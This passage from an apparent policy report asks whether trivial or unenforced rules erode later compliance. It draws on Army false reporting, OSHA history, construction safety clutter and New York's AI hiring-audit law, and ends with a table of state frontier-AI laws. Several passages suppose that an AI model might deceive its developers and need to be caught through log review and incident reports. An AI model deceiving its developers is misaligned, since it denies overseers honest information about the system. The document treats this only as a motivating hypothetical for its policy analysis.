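| Pointless rule, punished in 7 of 8 cases | 119 | 51 |
| Pointless rule, punished in 1 of 8 cases | 69 | 46 |
| Trivial rule that doesn't make the regulator look incompetent, punished in 7 of 8 cases | 145 | 78 |

If the company loses 60 points by reporting, it always reports the noticeable incident, but it reports the hidden one only if it has never faced a pointless rule. Strict enforcement almost cancels out the loss of respect where inspectors can check compliance, but not where they can't see what happened. If the company cared little about harm, with *H* at only 10, an enforced pointless rule would instead raise its reason to report a noticeable incident from 57 to 79, because it would have little faith in the regulator's judgment to lose.

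The most useful trivial rule is therefore cheap to follow, publicly enforced and has a clearly stated purpose. For example, a regulator could require every developer to send a one-line test message through the incident-reporting system twice a year and fine those that didn't. The message wouldn't make any model safer by itself, but nobody would mistake it for a misguided safety measure, because it would clearly be a drill. The regulator would gain practice, and companies would see that their rivals had to obey as well.

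Even in the simulations most favorable to silly rules, a trivial rule does harm if it isn't enforced, because it gives everyone more chances to see that enforcement has failed. The harm is greater when the rule is expensive to follow. If a useless audit costs each company $5 million and the state never checks who has done it, companies that obey are at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, and they have good reason to expect the same when a serious rule arrives.

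## Engineers and other professionals under rules they see as paperwork

Most of the experiments described so far paid strangers small sums to follow or break a rule they had just learned. An engineer at an AI company, by contrast, has a manager, a deadline and enough expertise to form her own view of what makes a model safe. Most research on people like her uses interviews and surveys rather than experiments.

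### Fourteen legal requirements at an AI startup

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a startup that makes AI products for training and supporting industrial workers. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements the researchers had extracted from the EU AI Act. Working in three groups, they listed what the company already did about each requirement and what else it could do. Then they all placed the resulting plans on a chart of effort against impact.

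The developers welcomed the requirement to log what the AI system does, because they already wanted such records to trace errors customers reported. They also rated telling users when they are dealing with AI as an easy win. Their ratings put technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management in the chart's "Money Pit" corner, for work that takes a lot of effort and achieves little. They felt that they already managed risk informally whenever they debugged, tested or reviewed code, and that the formal process would mainly serve auditors. Data governance was unpopular because the company builds on models that others have trained, and its staff struggled to work out what the rules on data required of them.

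Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed three of the plans for eight weeks after the workshop.

| Requirement | Staff opinion | Work done |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Useful for finding errors | About 32 hours installing logging software |
| Telling users about AI | Existing design already did it | About 2 hours checking and recording this |
| Technical documentation | "Negligible" value beyond compliance | About 8 hours drawing diagrams of the system |

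The developers had a low opinion of documentation but still helped produce some. It remained incomplete, but waiting to finish it was reasonable because the European Commission had still not released the simplified template it was required to provide for small companies. The popular logging project was also incomplete. Its software records which customer organization used the system but not which person checked the output. The law requires a record of that person for certain high-risk systems. An auditor would probably need that detail more than a developer fixing a bug would.

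The study therefore shows that AI staff see some legal requirements as paperwork, but not that they comply less with those requirements, other rules or later ones. The researchers warn that staff who experience compliance as box-ticking will treat it that way. This is plausible, but a study of three projects over eight weeks can't test it.

The workshop changed some opinions. One participant wrote afterwards that governance now seemed less like a "necessary evil" and could overlap with improving the product. Another had not realized how much the law and the company's own interests had in common. The group working on performance needed no persuading that logging was worthwhile, because its members noticed that software they already planned to install would meet the requirement. However, seven of the eight participants still agreed after the workshop that governance competes with product quality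 for time and resources. That competition soon affected the logging project. When the project hit a technical problem, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day for it, because a longer delay could have made the company miss a delivery to a customer.

These changes of opinion may not last, and some may have been politeness. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer as well as a researcher, and the survey asked participants for their names, so they were telling a colleague what they thought of his workshop. An outside researcher helped run the session, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The company also had no high-risk product, so the staff were discussing rules that mostly didn't bind them yet. Engineers who could delay a major release by admitting a problem might be harder to persuade.

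### What other studies of AI staff add

The review of 161 studies by Deng and colleagues suggests that lack of time causes superficial compliance more often than contempt for the rules does. More than 120 of the studies describe companies that give responsible-AI work, such as testing for bias or documenting models, a lower priority than other development. Practitioners in several studies feared that their reviews were turning into "check-the-box" exercises because they lacked the time and staff to do them properly. Many of these people had chosen the work and believed in it, so a regulator would be wrong to take their hurried forms as a sign that they thought the rules were pointless.

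The trend over time also fits poorly with the claim that early rules breed neglect. Studies from 2018 to 2022 often found that companies had no documentation of responsible-AI work. More recent ones describe standard procedures and specialist staff, and in some companies the quality of documentation counts toward employees' performance targets. European practitioners, who often mention the EU's privacy law, tend to be more aware of responsible AI than practitioners elsewhere, and four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities all found that privacy came first. If a decade of privacy paperwork had made AI staff cynical about regulation in general, one might expect European practitioners to be less aware of responsible AI and privacy to rank lower.

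But an engineer can be aware of her company's fairness policy and still regard it as a nuisance. Europe also differs from other regions in ways besides privacy law, and the studies used different samples and questions. Deng and colleagues themselves worry that the new procedures may amount to symbolic compliance.

Practitioners told researchers that they used the prospect of regulation to persuade managers to pay for responsible-AI work. Even a weak early rule might therefore give the people who care about safety a larger budget while irritating their colleagues. None of the studies measured both effects, so they don't show which is larger.

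These studies also provide little evidence about frontier developers. Deng and colleagues reviewed research collected up to August 2025, most of it on older kinds of AI that make predictions or classify data. They recommend studying companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the pace of work and the stakes may produce different habits.

### Running out of time or patience

A pointless rule can weaken a serious one by using up employees' willingness to comply. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) developed this idea in *The Compliance Budget* from interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow computer-security policies. The employees' decisions depended largely on the personal burdens and benefits of complying. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people put up with security tasks only up to a point, after which they comply less.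 They therefore advised companies to treat employees' willingness as a limited budget and use it where compliance matters most.

It matters whether the budget consists of time or of patience. Suppose the engineer spends four hours a month reviewing logs for signs of deception, and half of this work also helps her fix bugs, so only two hours feel like a sacrifice. Her company then adds a risk form that takes five hours a month. The form may be useless to her, or it may save her three hours of work elsewhere.

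| Monthly duties | Hours needed | Hours that feel like a sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Log review only | 4 | 2 |
| Log review and useless form | 9 | 7 |
| Log review and useful form | 9 | 4 |

If she will sacrifice at most six hours a month, only the useless form makes her cut back on something. If she has at most eight hours for these duties, and the time saved by the useful form comes too late to help, either form makes her cut back. In the second case the harm is displaced effort, which even a good rule can cause, so it makes no difference whether the form is pointless.

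An engineer who has to cut something may finish the form she despises and skim the logs she considers more important, because her manager can check the form more easily than how carefully she reads the logs.

Under either version of the budget, repealing the form would solve the problem at once by freeing the time and patience it used. Early theater could weaken compliance with a rule introduced after the repeal only if it had shrunk the budget itself, so that an engineer who once tolerated six hours of unrewarding work would now tolerate only three. Beautement and colleagues think organizations can shift the point at which employees stop complying, but they didn't follow anyone over time to see whether bad rules had shifted it.

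*Comply or die is dead*, a larger interview study from the same field, analyzed the reasons that 126 employees gave for breaking security policies. Conflict with productive work was prominent among them, which fits the basic idea. This is evidence that employees break inconvenient rules, but it doesn't show that they broke other rules too. A policy can also get in the way of work without being pointless.

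Safety researchers have found something similar on building sites. In 2018, Drew Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. They attributed clutter to duplicated tasks, rules applied beyond the work they were meant for, and simple precautions specified in too much detail. Clutter accumulates because adding a task is easier than removing one. An accident gives managers a reason to introduce a new form, but few events prompt them to ask whether an old one still helps.

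For *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety experts, and one researcher spent about 200 hours shadowing 26 people at 11 American sites. The researchers distinguish "pure" clutter, which has little value however a company carries it out, from "conditional" clutter, which is useful work made wasteful by its design or delivery. Three of their four families of clutter are conditional: safety work that is excessive, irrelevant to the job or inaccessible to the people who need it. Much of what workers dismiss as pointless may therefore be useful safety work that is badly designed or delivered.

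Paperwork took these workers away from other safety tasks. One supervisor complained that it kept him from being on site. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), an article from the Australian workplace safety institute AIHS, quotes an electrician who went further: "I do not believe any of these help us be safe." The word "any" is worrying because it suggests that useless paperwork had discredited useful paperwork too. RMIT's *Decluttering occupational health and safety management systems*, a summary of interviews in Australia and New Zealand, also lists worker disengagement and reduced trust among the effects of clutter.

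But these are opinions about clutter, and a worker who has lost faith in paperwork may still check his harness. Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet firmly established that clutter directly causes serious injuries. The construction studies provide good evidence that useless tasks compete with useful ones while both are in force, much weaker evidence that workers come to disrespect other rules, and no evidence about how workers treat a new rule after the old clutter is gone.

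### False reports in the US Army

Professionals who can't do everything a rule demands, and can't admit it, may start to lie. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) found that such lying had become routine in the US Army. The two researchers, both retired officers at the Army War College, held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Many at first insisted that they had never filed a false report, but after about 20 minutes they usually began to describe "fudging" or "checking the box" and gave examples.

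A 2002 study counted 297 days of mandatory training a year for Army company commanders, who had only 256 days for it. Army inspectors found in 2012 that companies at all 16 locations they visited were unable to complete everything required before a deployment. Commanders could rarely report the shortfall, because their superiors expected full compliance. One captain said squads of nine would have their smartest member take an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate.

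Pointless rules explain only part of this. Even if every course had been excellent, 41 days of training would not have fitted into the year, so the officers would still have left some of it undone or reported it falsely. Pointlessness probably influenced which courses they chose to fake. An AI company could create the same pressure with sensible rules if it required more safety tests than its staff could run before a release date and refused to accept an honest "not done".

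The false reports extended well beyond training. A captain said his unit had for months reported 90% of its vehicles as ready, although he believed they would all break down if anyone ordered him to move them. Officers routinely invented dates for counseling sessions that had never taken place. In Iraq, one unit had orders to inspect 150 polling sites. A colonel considered this impossible, but the unit filled in the spreadsheet anyway.

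The most troubling example comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, where every contact with the enemy required a "storyboard", a set of presentation slides describing what had happened. A senior officer told Wong and Gerras that some people didn't report enemy contact because they thought the storyboard was useless and didn't want the trouble of making one. At an AI company, a tedious form attached to every report of a deceptive model could have the same effect. An engineer with no objection to telling the state about the model might still close the log to avoid the form.

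A captain who did submit his storyboards said their quality fell after the first couple of months, when he began copying old ones for similar incidents. His account suggests that people can follow a tiresome rule carefully at first and gradually become careless. An experiment as short as the traffic-light one would be too short to show this decline.

Wong and Gerras attribute the spread of dishonesty to "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time she signs for a session that didn't happen, but feel nothing after hundreds of signatures. Euphemisms such as "giving them what they want" make lying easier. So does distance, since officers who would hate to lie to a commander's face are more comfortable ticking a false box on a checklist. Officers also doubted that anyone used the information they submitted. One captain imagined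 his storyboards going to a "magic storyboard heaven" and admitted he didn't know where they went.

This is vivid and fairly convincing evidence of bad behavior under rules that officers saw as useless or impossible to follow. The officers had little to gain by describing themselves as liars, and Pentagon staff who received the data agreed that it was unreliable. One of them said he used to submit inaccurate data himself when he served in a unit.

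It is much less clear whether dishonesty spread from some rules to others. Officers gave false reports about training, vehicles and counseling, but they may have had a separate reason in each case. The captain who exaggerated his vehicles' readiness said the figure "carried no weight", so he could have made it up even if he had never faked a training certificate. Wong and Gerras also had no comparison group of officers with fewer requirements. They acknowledge that such dishonesty may always have existed quietly in the Army and in most large bureaucracies. If so, the growth in mandatory training can't explain all of it.

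The study also offers only suggestive evidence about compliance with later rules. If ethical fading works as Wong and Gerras describe, an officer who has spent ten years signing false forms should find the next one easier to sign, even if it concerns something vital. But they infer this from psychological theory and officers' recollections, and didn't observe the same officers before and after a new rule.

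One of their remedies would apply to AI companies with little change. They suggest that leaders aim for full compliance everywhere but accept it when units report only 85% in some areas. An engineer who can leave a box empty and write "no time" doesn't have to lie, and her manager learns which requirements the company isn't meeting.

### Scientists and ethics boards

Surveys of scientists come closer to testing whether resentment of one procedure affects behavior elsewhere. *Scientists' perceptions of organizational justice and self-reported misbehaviors* (Martinson and colleagues, 2006) found that scientists who thought their profession distributed rewards unfairly, or that its procedures were unfair, were more likely to admit to behavior that compromised the integrity of their research. The misbehavior didn't have to involve the procedure the scientist resented, so unlike the research on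 clutter, the survey links grievances to conduct under other rules.

In a follow-up, *The Importance of Organizational Justice in Ensuring Research Integrity* (2010), Martinson, Crain and colleagues sent questionnaires to 5,000 biomedical and social scientists at 50 leading American universities. Their theory covered a wider range of possible grievances than the earlier study, including treatment by regulators as well as by departments and universities. Again, scientists who thought their workplace was fair reported better behavior.

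Neither survey can show that unfairness caused the misconduct. A scientist who has trimmed inconvenient data has a motive to believe that the system is rigged, and ambitious people in very competitive fields may both cheat and complain more. Both surveys also concern unfairness rather than pointlessness. Police Chief Magazine's *Organizational Justice Affects Officer Attitudes toward Misconduct* describes a survey of just under 16,000 officers in 101 agencies that has the same limitation. That survey also measured attitudes toward misconduct rather than misconduct itself.

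Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher applied the idea more directly to regulation in *The IRB Paradox* (2005). Institutional review boards (IRBs) are the committees that must approve American research on human subjects. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher argued that boards that are overzealous or treat researchers unfairly may encourage some researchers to deceive them, and that the boards will rarely find out. For example, a psychologist whose harmless questionnaire took months to approve might describe her next study as simpler than it is. If that study carries a real risk of distressing participants, the board will have lost the chance to protect them.

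This case resembles the claim about AI more closely than any other in this section. The same authority handles trivial and serious matters, the professional meets it repeatedly, and her honesty in the later case protects the public. But the argument rests on theories of organizational justice and doesn't measure how often researchers deceive review boards. A direct test would compare researchers whose first application happened to go to a pedantic board member with researchers who got a reasonable one, then audit how accurately both groups described their later studies.

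### Can professionals tell vital rules from trivial ones?

One objection to the claim that regulatory theater weakens later compliance is that experts don't treat all rules alike. A surgeon who mocks the hospital's mandatory course on email etiquette still counts her instruments before closing the wound. If AI engineers make the same distinction, contempt for a useless form shouldn't make them less likely to follow a serious safety rule.

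There is some evidence that people judge rules separately. The startup's staff liked the EU AI Act's logging duty and disliked its documentation duty, but they didn't reject the Act as a whole. The American managers surveyed by Rorie and colleagues were more willing to ignore a compliance order than to release toxins, and in the dice experiments dishonesty hardly spread to a dissimilar rule. Army officers also distinguished between their duties. The captain who copied his storyboards had still debriefed properly and reported each incident by radio or in person. With four hours between missions, he thought the time was better spent planning the next one, and he may well have been right.

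Sorting rules in this way can even protect the serious ones. When an organization demands more than people can do, those who treat every rule as equal may run out of time before they reach the vital ones. An engineer who rushes through a useless form to spend longer on the logs makes the company safer, even though she is breaking a rule.

The weakness in this objection is how professionals sort the rules. Staff at the startup rated requirements highly if they helped users or developers and poorly if they mainly helped auditors and regulators. That is a sensible way to judge whether a rule improves a product, but not whether it prevents a disaster. They rated formal risk management poorly, which may have been correct for a small company with no high-risk product. But if a company's next model might be able to deceive its developers, a formal process that forces people to look for dangers they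 would rather not find could be one of its most important rules.

Army officers seem to have used a similar test, asking whether anyone would act on a report. A false figure for vehicle readiness felt harmless because nobody had ever responded to it, but it would have become dangerous once a commander relied on it. The obvious importance of a duty didn't always prevent dishonesty. Wong and Gerras mention that nearly half of the nuclear missile launch officers at one Air Force base took part in or knew about cheating on an exam about the launch systems, though they don't establish whether those officers regarded the exam as a formality.

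Raheemy and colleagues warn that clutter hides which safety activities protect people and which are only symbolic. A worker who could probably pick out the one form that matters from three may well give up when there are 30 and treat them all alike. Legal language can have a similar effect. One participant in the startup's workshop thought the requirements "could mean everything and nothing", even after the researchers had simplified them.

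Many of the serious duties in frontier AI law involve reporting to outsiders. An engineer who judges rules by their benefit to users and colleagues will tend to mistake these duties for paperwork, even if she has never had to fill out a useless form. Earlier theater could make this mistake more likely by giving her examples of reports that nobody read. The startup's experience with logging suggests that the mistake would be less likely if the state sent engineers useful information from other companies' incident reports, such as the signs that had revealed a deceptive model elsewhere. Reporting would then help engineers do their own jobs.

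## Firms under trivial or unenforced rules

AI safety laws mostly place their duties on companies. A company can come to treat rules less seriously, even though it can't feel contempt itself, because its lawyers decide which duties matter, its managers decide how much to spend on them, and new employees copy the habits of old ones. These habits can outlast the contempt that produced them. For example, an engineer who hated her risk form may leave after two years, while her team keeps using the half-empty template she made to finish it faster. But a company can also comply despite its engineers' opinions if a compliance officer with no view of the form follows up on every blank box.

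### Fear, reputation and duty

Researchers usually sort companies' reasons for obeying regulations into three groups: fear of legal punishment, fear of a hostile public reaction, and managers' own commitment to obeying the law (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham 2009, *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*).

A pointless rule should affect some of these motives more than others. If nobody enforces it, companies may become less afraid of the regulator. Their concern for their reputation should hardly change, since few customers would abandon a company for breaking a rule they also find silly. The rule might weaken managers' sense of duty to obey the law, but it gives them no reason to care less about injuries.

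In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) studied how companies respond to news of penalties against others. They chose eight American pollution cases, including that of a Kentucky chemical plant whose corroded pipes had released about 24,000 gallons of sulfuric acid solution. They telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries.

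The survey found little sign that officials who knew of more penalties expected a greater risk of punishment, or that those who expected a greater risk did more to comply. Both links should have appeared if fear were the main motive. Only 42% of the officials recognized the case from their own industry. The median official recalled eight fines anywhere in the country over the previous year or two, although Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. Yet 63% said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most often they had reviewed their compliance program, but 32% had changed their equipment.

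Thornton and colleagues think the news mostly reminded companies to check that their own routines were working. It also reassured those that had already paid for pollution controls by showing that rivals who saved money by cheating were getting caught. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, similarly thought 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply as long as the 5% were caught and punished.

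The survey wasn't designed to test this explanation rigorously, and officials were describing their own good conduct. But if most companies comply by default, without recalculating the risk for each rule, one silly rule is unlikely to change much. Routinely ignoring violations is more dangerous, because it removes the reassurance that Bowles's 75% need.

Penalties may also have to seem deserved before they reassure anyone. When told what the punishment had been in their industry's case, 85% of officials thought it reasonable, and most of the others who gave an opinion thought it too lenient. But those offenses were serious, and managers who read that a rival was fined for a missing form may sympathize with the rival.

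Thornton and colleagues studied companies that had faced serious environmental enforcement for more than 25 years, and they warn that their results provide little evidence about the early years of a regulatory program. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004) drew on interviews with managers in the chemical and electroplating industries and found that the general effect of sustained inspection mattered more than individual penalties. AI developers have no comparable history with a safety regulator, so their default response to regulation is still forming. Early rules could influence it more than the same rules would influence a chemical company today.

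Companies may also break rules simply because there are too many of them, as with the Army's training requirements. Thornton and colleagues cite a survey of American environmental lawyers who blamed noncompliance mainly on how many rules there were, how complex they were and how often they changed, and much less on the cost of obeying them. Having fewer rules would help a company that has lost track of its duties, whatever it thinks of the regulator.

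### When documents count as compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how companies can satisfy a law with documents and offices, and how courts can come to accept these as proof of compliance. Her main example was employment discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left employers unsure how to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers proposed written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. As employers copied one another, these became the normal way to show compliance. Lawyers then cited them in court, and some judges treated their existence as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether they worked.

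In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues tested the last step using 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over time to defer to these policies and offices. They deferred most when the workers had little power, or when the case depended on features of the organization that judges couldn't observe directly. AI regulators will often be in a similar position, because they can easily confirm that a developer has published a safety framework but will find it much harder to tell whether the framework has changed how anyone tests a model.

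Edelman's theory is a rival explanation for poor compliance with a serious rule because it doesn't require anyone to despise the law. A personnel manager may sincerely believe in a complaint procedure that helps no one, though some procedures do help. If a rule is vague, companies may respond by producing documents even when it is the first rule they have faced.

Early theater could still weaken later compliance by lowering the regulator's standards, even if companies respect the law as much as before. Suppose a regulator spends three years accepting a company's risk forms without reading them. When a serious rule takes effect, the company can offer the same forms as evidence of good practice, and the regulator will find it awkward to reject documents it has always approved.

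### Trivial standards at OSHA

The history of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) comes close to a test of the claim, because the same agency imposed many trivial rules and then some very serious ones. The 1970 law that created OSHA gave it two years to adopt existing federal and industry standards without the usual consultation, and in 1971 it adopted thousands at once. Industry bodies had written many of these as voluntary advice, and some were excessively detailed or out of date. One governed the shape of toilet seats, and another banned ice in drinking water, a precaution from when people cut ice from polluted lakes. In 1978, under a new head, Eula Bingham, the agency revoked 928 provisions.

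*Going by the Book* (1982), by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, is the classic account of the resentment that trivial rules cause. They called a regulation unreasonable if obeying it would not bring the intended benefit or would cost far more than the benefit was worth. A rule that is sensible in general can be unreasonable at a particular site. For example, a guardrail that prevents falls in most factories may protect nobody in a workshop where no one walks near the edge. Rules have to cover the worst companies, so they often demand too much of the others, and an inspector who enforces every line makes this worse. Bardach and Kagan argued that managers who meet such inspectors stop sharing information, contest citations and do only what the law requires. They preferred inspectors who could overlook harmless violations and concentrate on real hazards.

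This plausibly describes how unreasonable enforcement damages cooperation while it continues, but it doesn't establish that the damage lasts after the agency repeals its silly rules. Kagan's later work is weak evidence that it doesn't last. Businesses had also complained loudly about environmental regulation, but by the time he and his colleagues surveyed the 233 facilities, many American companies took its legitimacy for granted.

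OSHA's cotton dust standard is a more direct comparison, since the agency issued it in 1978, the year it revoked the trivial provisions. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, a disabling disease of textile workers. The textile industry fought the standard to the Supreme Court and lost in 1981. Companies nevertheless installed cleaner machinery, and W. Kip Viscusi concluded in *Cotton Dust Regulation* (1985) that the standard was already reducing the disease. Seven years of trivial rules, such as those about toilet seats, had not made a serious rule impossible to enforce. But the new machinery also made mills more productive, so they had a commercial reason to comply.

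Woodworking companies also complied better than OSHA's reputation would suggest. David Weil's *If OSHA Is So Bad, Why Is Compliance So Good?* (1996) examined custom woodworking plants from 1972 to 1991. Inspections were infrequent and penalties low, yet compliance with machine-guarding standards was high, especially after an inspection.

Injury rates are harder to interpret. American private employers recorded 10.9 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 1972 and 2.4 in 2023, but over those decades much employment moved from factories to safer workplaces. The effects of individual inspections are more informative. Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff estimated in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (2005) that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries at a plant by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and only 1% in 1992–98. Inspections achieved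 most in the years just after 1978, when one would expect them to achieve least if the trivial standards had left manufacturers contemptuous of the agency.

None of this rules out a moderate loss of compliance. Inspections work partly through fear, so they could succeed even where managers had lost all respect for OSHA, while plants that were never inspected cut corners. No comparable group of American companies got the serious rules without the trivial ones. OSHA's history is therefore good evidence against a collapse in compliance, but it can't show whether compliance would have been five percentage points higher if the agency had started with a shorter rulebook.

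The political damage is easier to see. In 1976, the year OSHA was ridiculed for a booklet warning farmers that wet manure is slippery, Congress used OSHA's budget to exempt farms with ten or fewer workers from enforcement. It also stopped the agency from fining most employers for minor first offenses. The exemption applied whether or not a farmer resented OSHA, and it let careless farmers ignore the agency's safety standards without fear of an inspector. Ridicule can therefore leave workers less safe even if no company becomes less willing to obey the rules that still bind it.

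### An AI hiring law that few employers acknowledged

New York City's Local Law 144 is a more recent test that concerns AI directly. Since July 2023, employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools have had to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

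For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these audits in late 2023. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for longer and collected 116 audits up to November 2024, but found them for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

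These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and outsiders can't tell which employers the law covers. A missing audit could mean a violation, but it could also mean that the employer has no such tool or has decided that its tool falls outside the law. The researchers call this ambiguity "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

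Some of the confusion was probably genuine. Mufson, DiGennaro and Lamm (2023) wrote in *Gauging The Scope Of NYC's New AI Employment Law* that employers had clamored for clearer guidance before enforcement began, and that many questions remained after the city provided some. But the ambiguity was also convenient for employers. Management-side lawyers told Law360 that employers could opt out by keeping a human in the chain of decisions.

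Employers also had a good reason to keep unfavorable results private. An audit with a low impact ratio could help a rejected candidate sue, or attract federal investigators. The city's maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If a company thought withholding an audit carried a 1% chance of that penalty, its expected loss would be about $5,500. If it thought posting the audit carried a 1% chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case, its expected loss would be $10,000. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports that the students found, only nine were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers posted mainly favorable ones.

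Companies that buy an audit and hide it seem to think the results matter a great deal. There are better reasons to call the published audits uninformative. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between results for one position and results combined across many. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and the reverse for another, the combined ratio of their selection rates is 1, even though the ratio for each job is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing data on candidates' race or sex could conceal ratios below 0.8. An employer that understood these flaws might reasonably doubt the audit's value, but there is little direct evidence that such doubts explain why so few audits were posted.

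Weak enforcement is much better documented. The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the state auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible agency. The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city accepted a posted document as compliance without looking hard at its contents, which is close to what Edelman described.

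Timko and Schmidt add, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance, but such evidence would have been hard to collect under this law. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but refused to create a process for finding violations beyond those in complaints. Both accounts come from firms that advise employers on such laws and benefit if clients expect a crackdown, but the figures come from the auditors.

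The best explanation for why so few employers published bias audits under Local Law 144 is that the law's definition let them conclude they weren't covered, while publishing carried a risk and not publishing carried almost none. Contempt for a useless rule may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the low numbers. This makes the law a good example of companies learning from a regulator's conduct that they can ignore it, but a poor example of regulatory theater causing disregard for rules.

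New evidence may soon show whether they carry that lesson over to other rules. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency, with a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has taken an interest in algorithmic decisions. The city council has also banned personalized pricing, in which a seller uses data about customers to charge them different amounts. Some retailers that ignored the hiring law will now face a different rule from the same agency. Researchers could compare how quickly they and similar retailers that never used hiring software stop personalizing prices. If both groups comply equally once enforcement begins, two years of ignoring the hiring law will have done little lasting harm.

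### What early rules leave behind

Early rules also leave companies with staff, records and routines that they can use to meet later duties. In the pollution survey, some officials responded to news of a penalty by reviewing their compliance program, which they could do only because they already had one. Companies with at least 100 employees had about 3.5 times the odds of taking some action, perhaps because they had more people to do it.

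Privacy law shows how large this capacity can become. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer. A year later, the International Association of Privacy Professionals estimated that about 500,000 organizations had registered one. An organization with such an officer can at least start with someone who knows where its data is when it has to account for its AI systems, though some of these officers surely do little.

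The number of compliance staff doesn't show whether they prevent harm. Langevoort (2016), a legal scholar, notes that consultants sell expensive compliance products to directors who want to protect themselves, and that compliance staff who want bigger budgets support these purchases. On Edelman's account, a larger compliance office could produce more convincing symbols of compliance.

Better evidence comes from American employers' efforts to promote more women and Black employees. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Diversity training and managers' evaluations achieved little by themselves. Workplaces that made particular people responsible for results, such as a committee or a dedicated manager, saw the broadest gains, and some other programs worked better there. Some programs also worked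 better at employers under federal affirmative-action rules, which typically led them to put a manager in charge of compliance. So an office created because of one rule seems to have made other measures more effective. However, the employers weren't chosen at random, and promoting people fairly is a different task from finding dangerous behavior in a model.

Capacity can outweigh a loss of respect because an engineer must first raise the problem, and the company must then report it to the state. In the invented figures below, earlier trivial rules make engineers six percentage points less likely to speak up, about the same loss as estimated earlier for a similar duty. But the company also still has the office left over from those rules, which makes it more reliable at handling reports.

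| Company's history | Incidents that engineers raise | Raised incidents that the company reports | Incidents that reach the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier rules | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Earlier trivial rules | 74% | 85% | 63% |

The office has to raise the company's reporting rate from 70% to about 76% to make up for the engineers' silence. That seems achievable at a company that previously had no procedure, but if a company already reported 95% of what its engineers raised, even a perfect office couldn't make up the loss. Nobody has measured these rates at an AI developer, so the net effect there is unknown.

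A rule prepares companies for later rules only if they do the work it requires. Some of OSHA's early standards were silly, but they brought inspectors into factories and gave managers a reason to appoint someone to deal with them. Local Law 144 created some business for auditors, but an employer whose lawyers decided that the law didn't apply had no reason to hire anyone or keep any records. When the next rule on hiring software arrives, that employer will have to start from scratch.

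## In what order to introduce frontier AI safety obligations

New York City's hiring law went wrong partly because its requirements took effect before employers knew whether the law covered them and before the city had a serious way to check compliance. Governments that regulate frontier AI developers also have to decide which duties to introduce first and what should be ready before each one starts.

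### The rules in December 2026

| Rules | What they require | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Office of Emergency Services takes reports; attorney general can seek fines | January 2026 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | State criteria for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors | Government Operations Agency | Criteria by May 2027, registry by January 2029 |
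| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, with more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit | Emergency management agency takes reports; attorney general enforces | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
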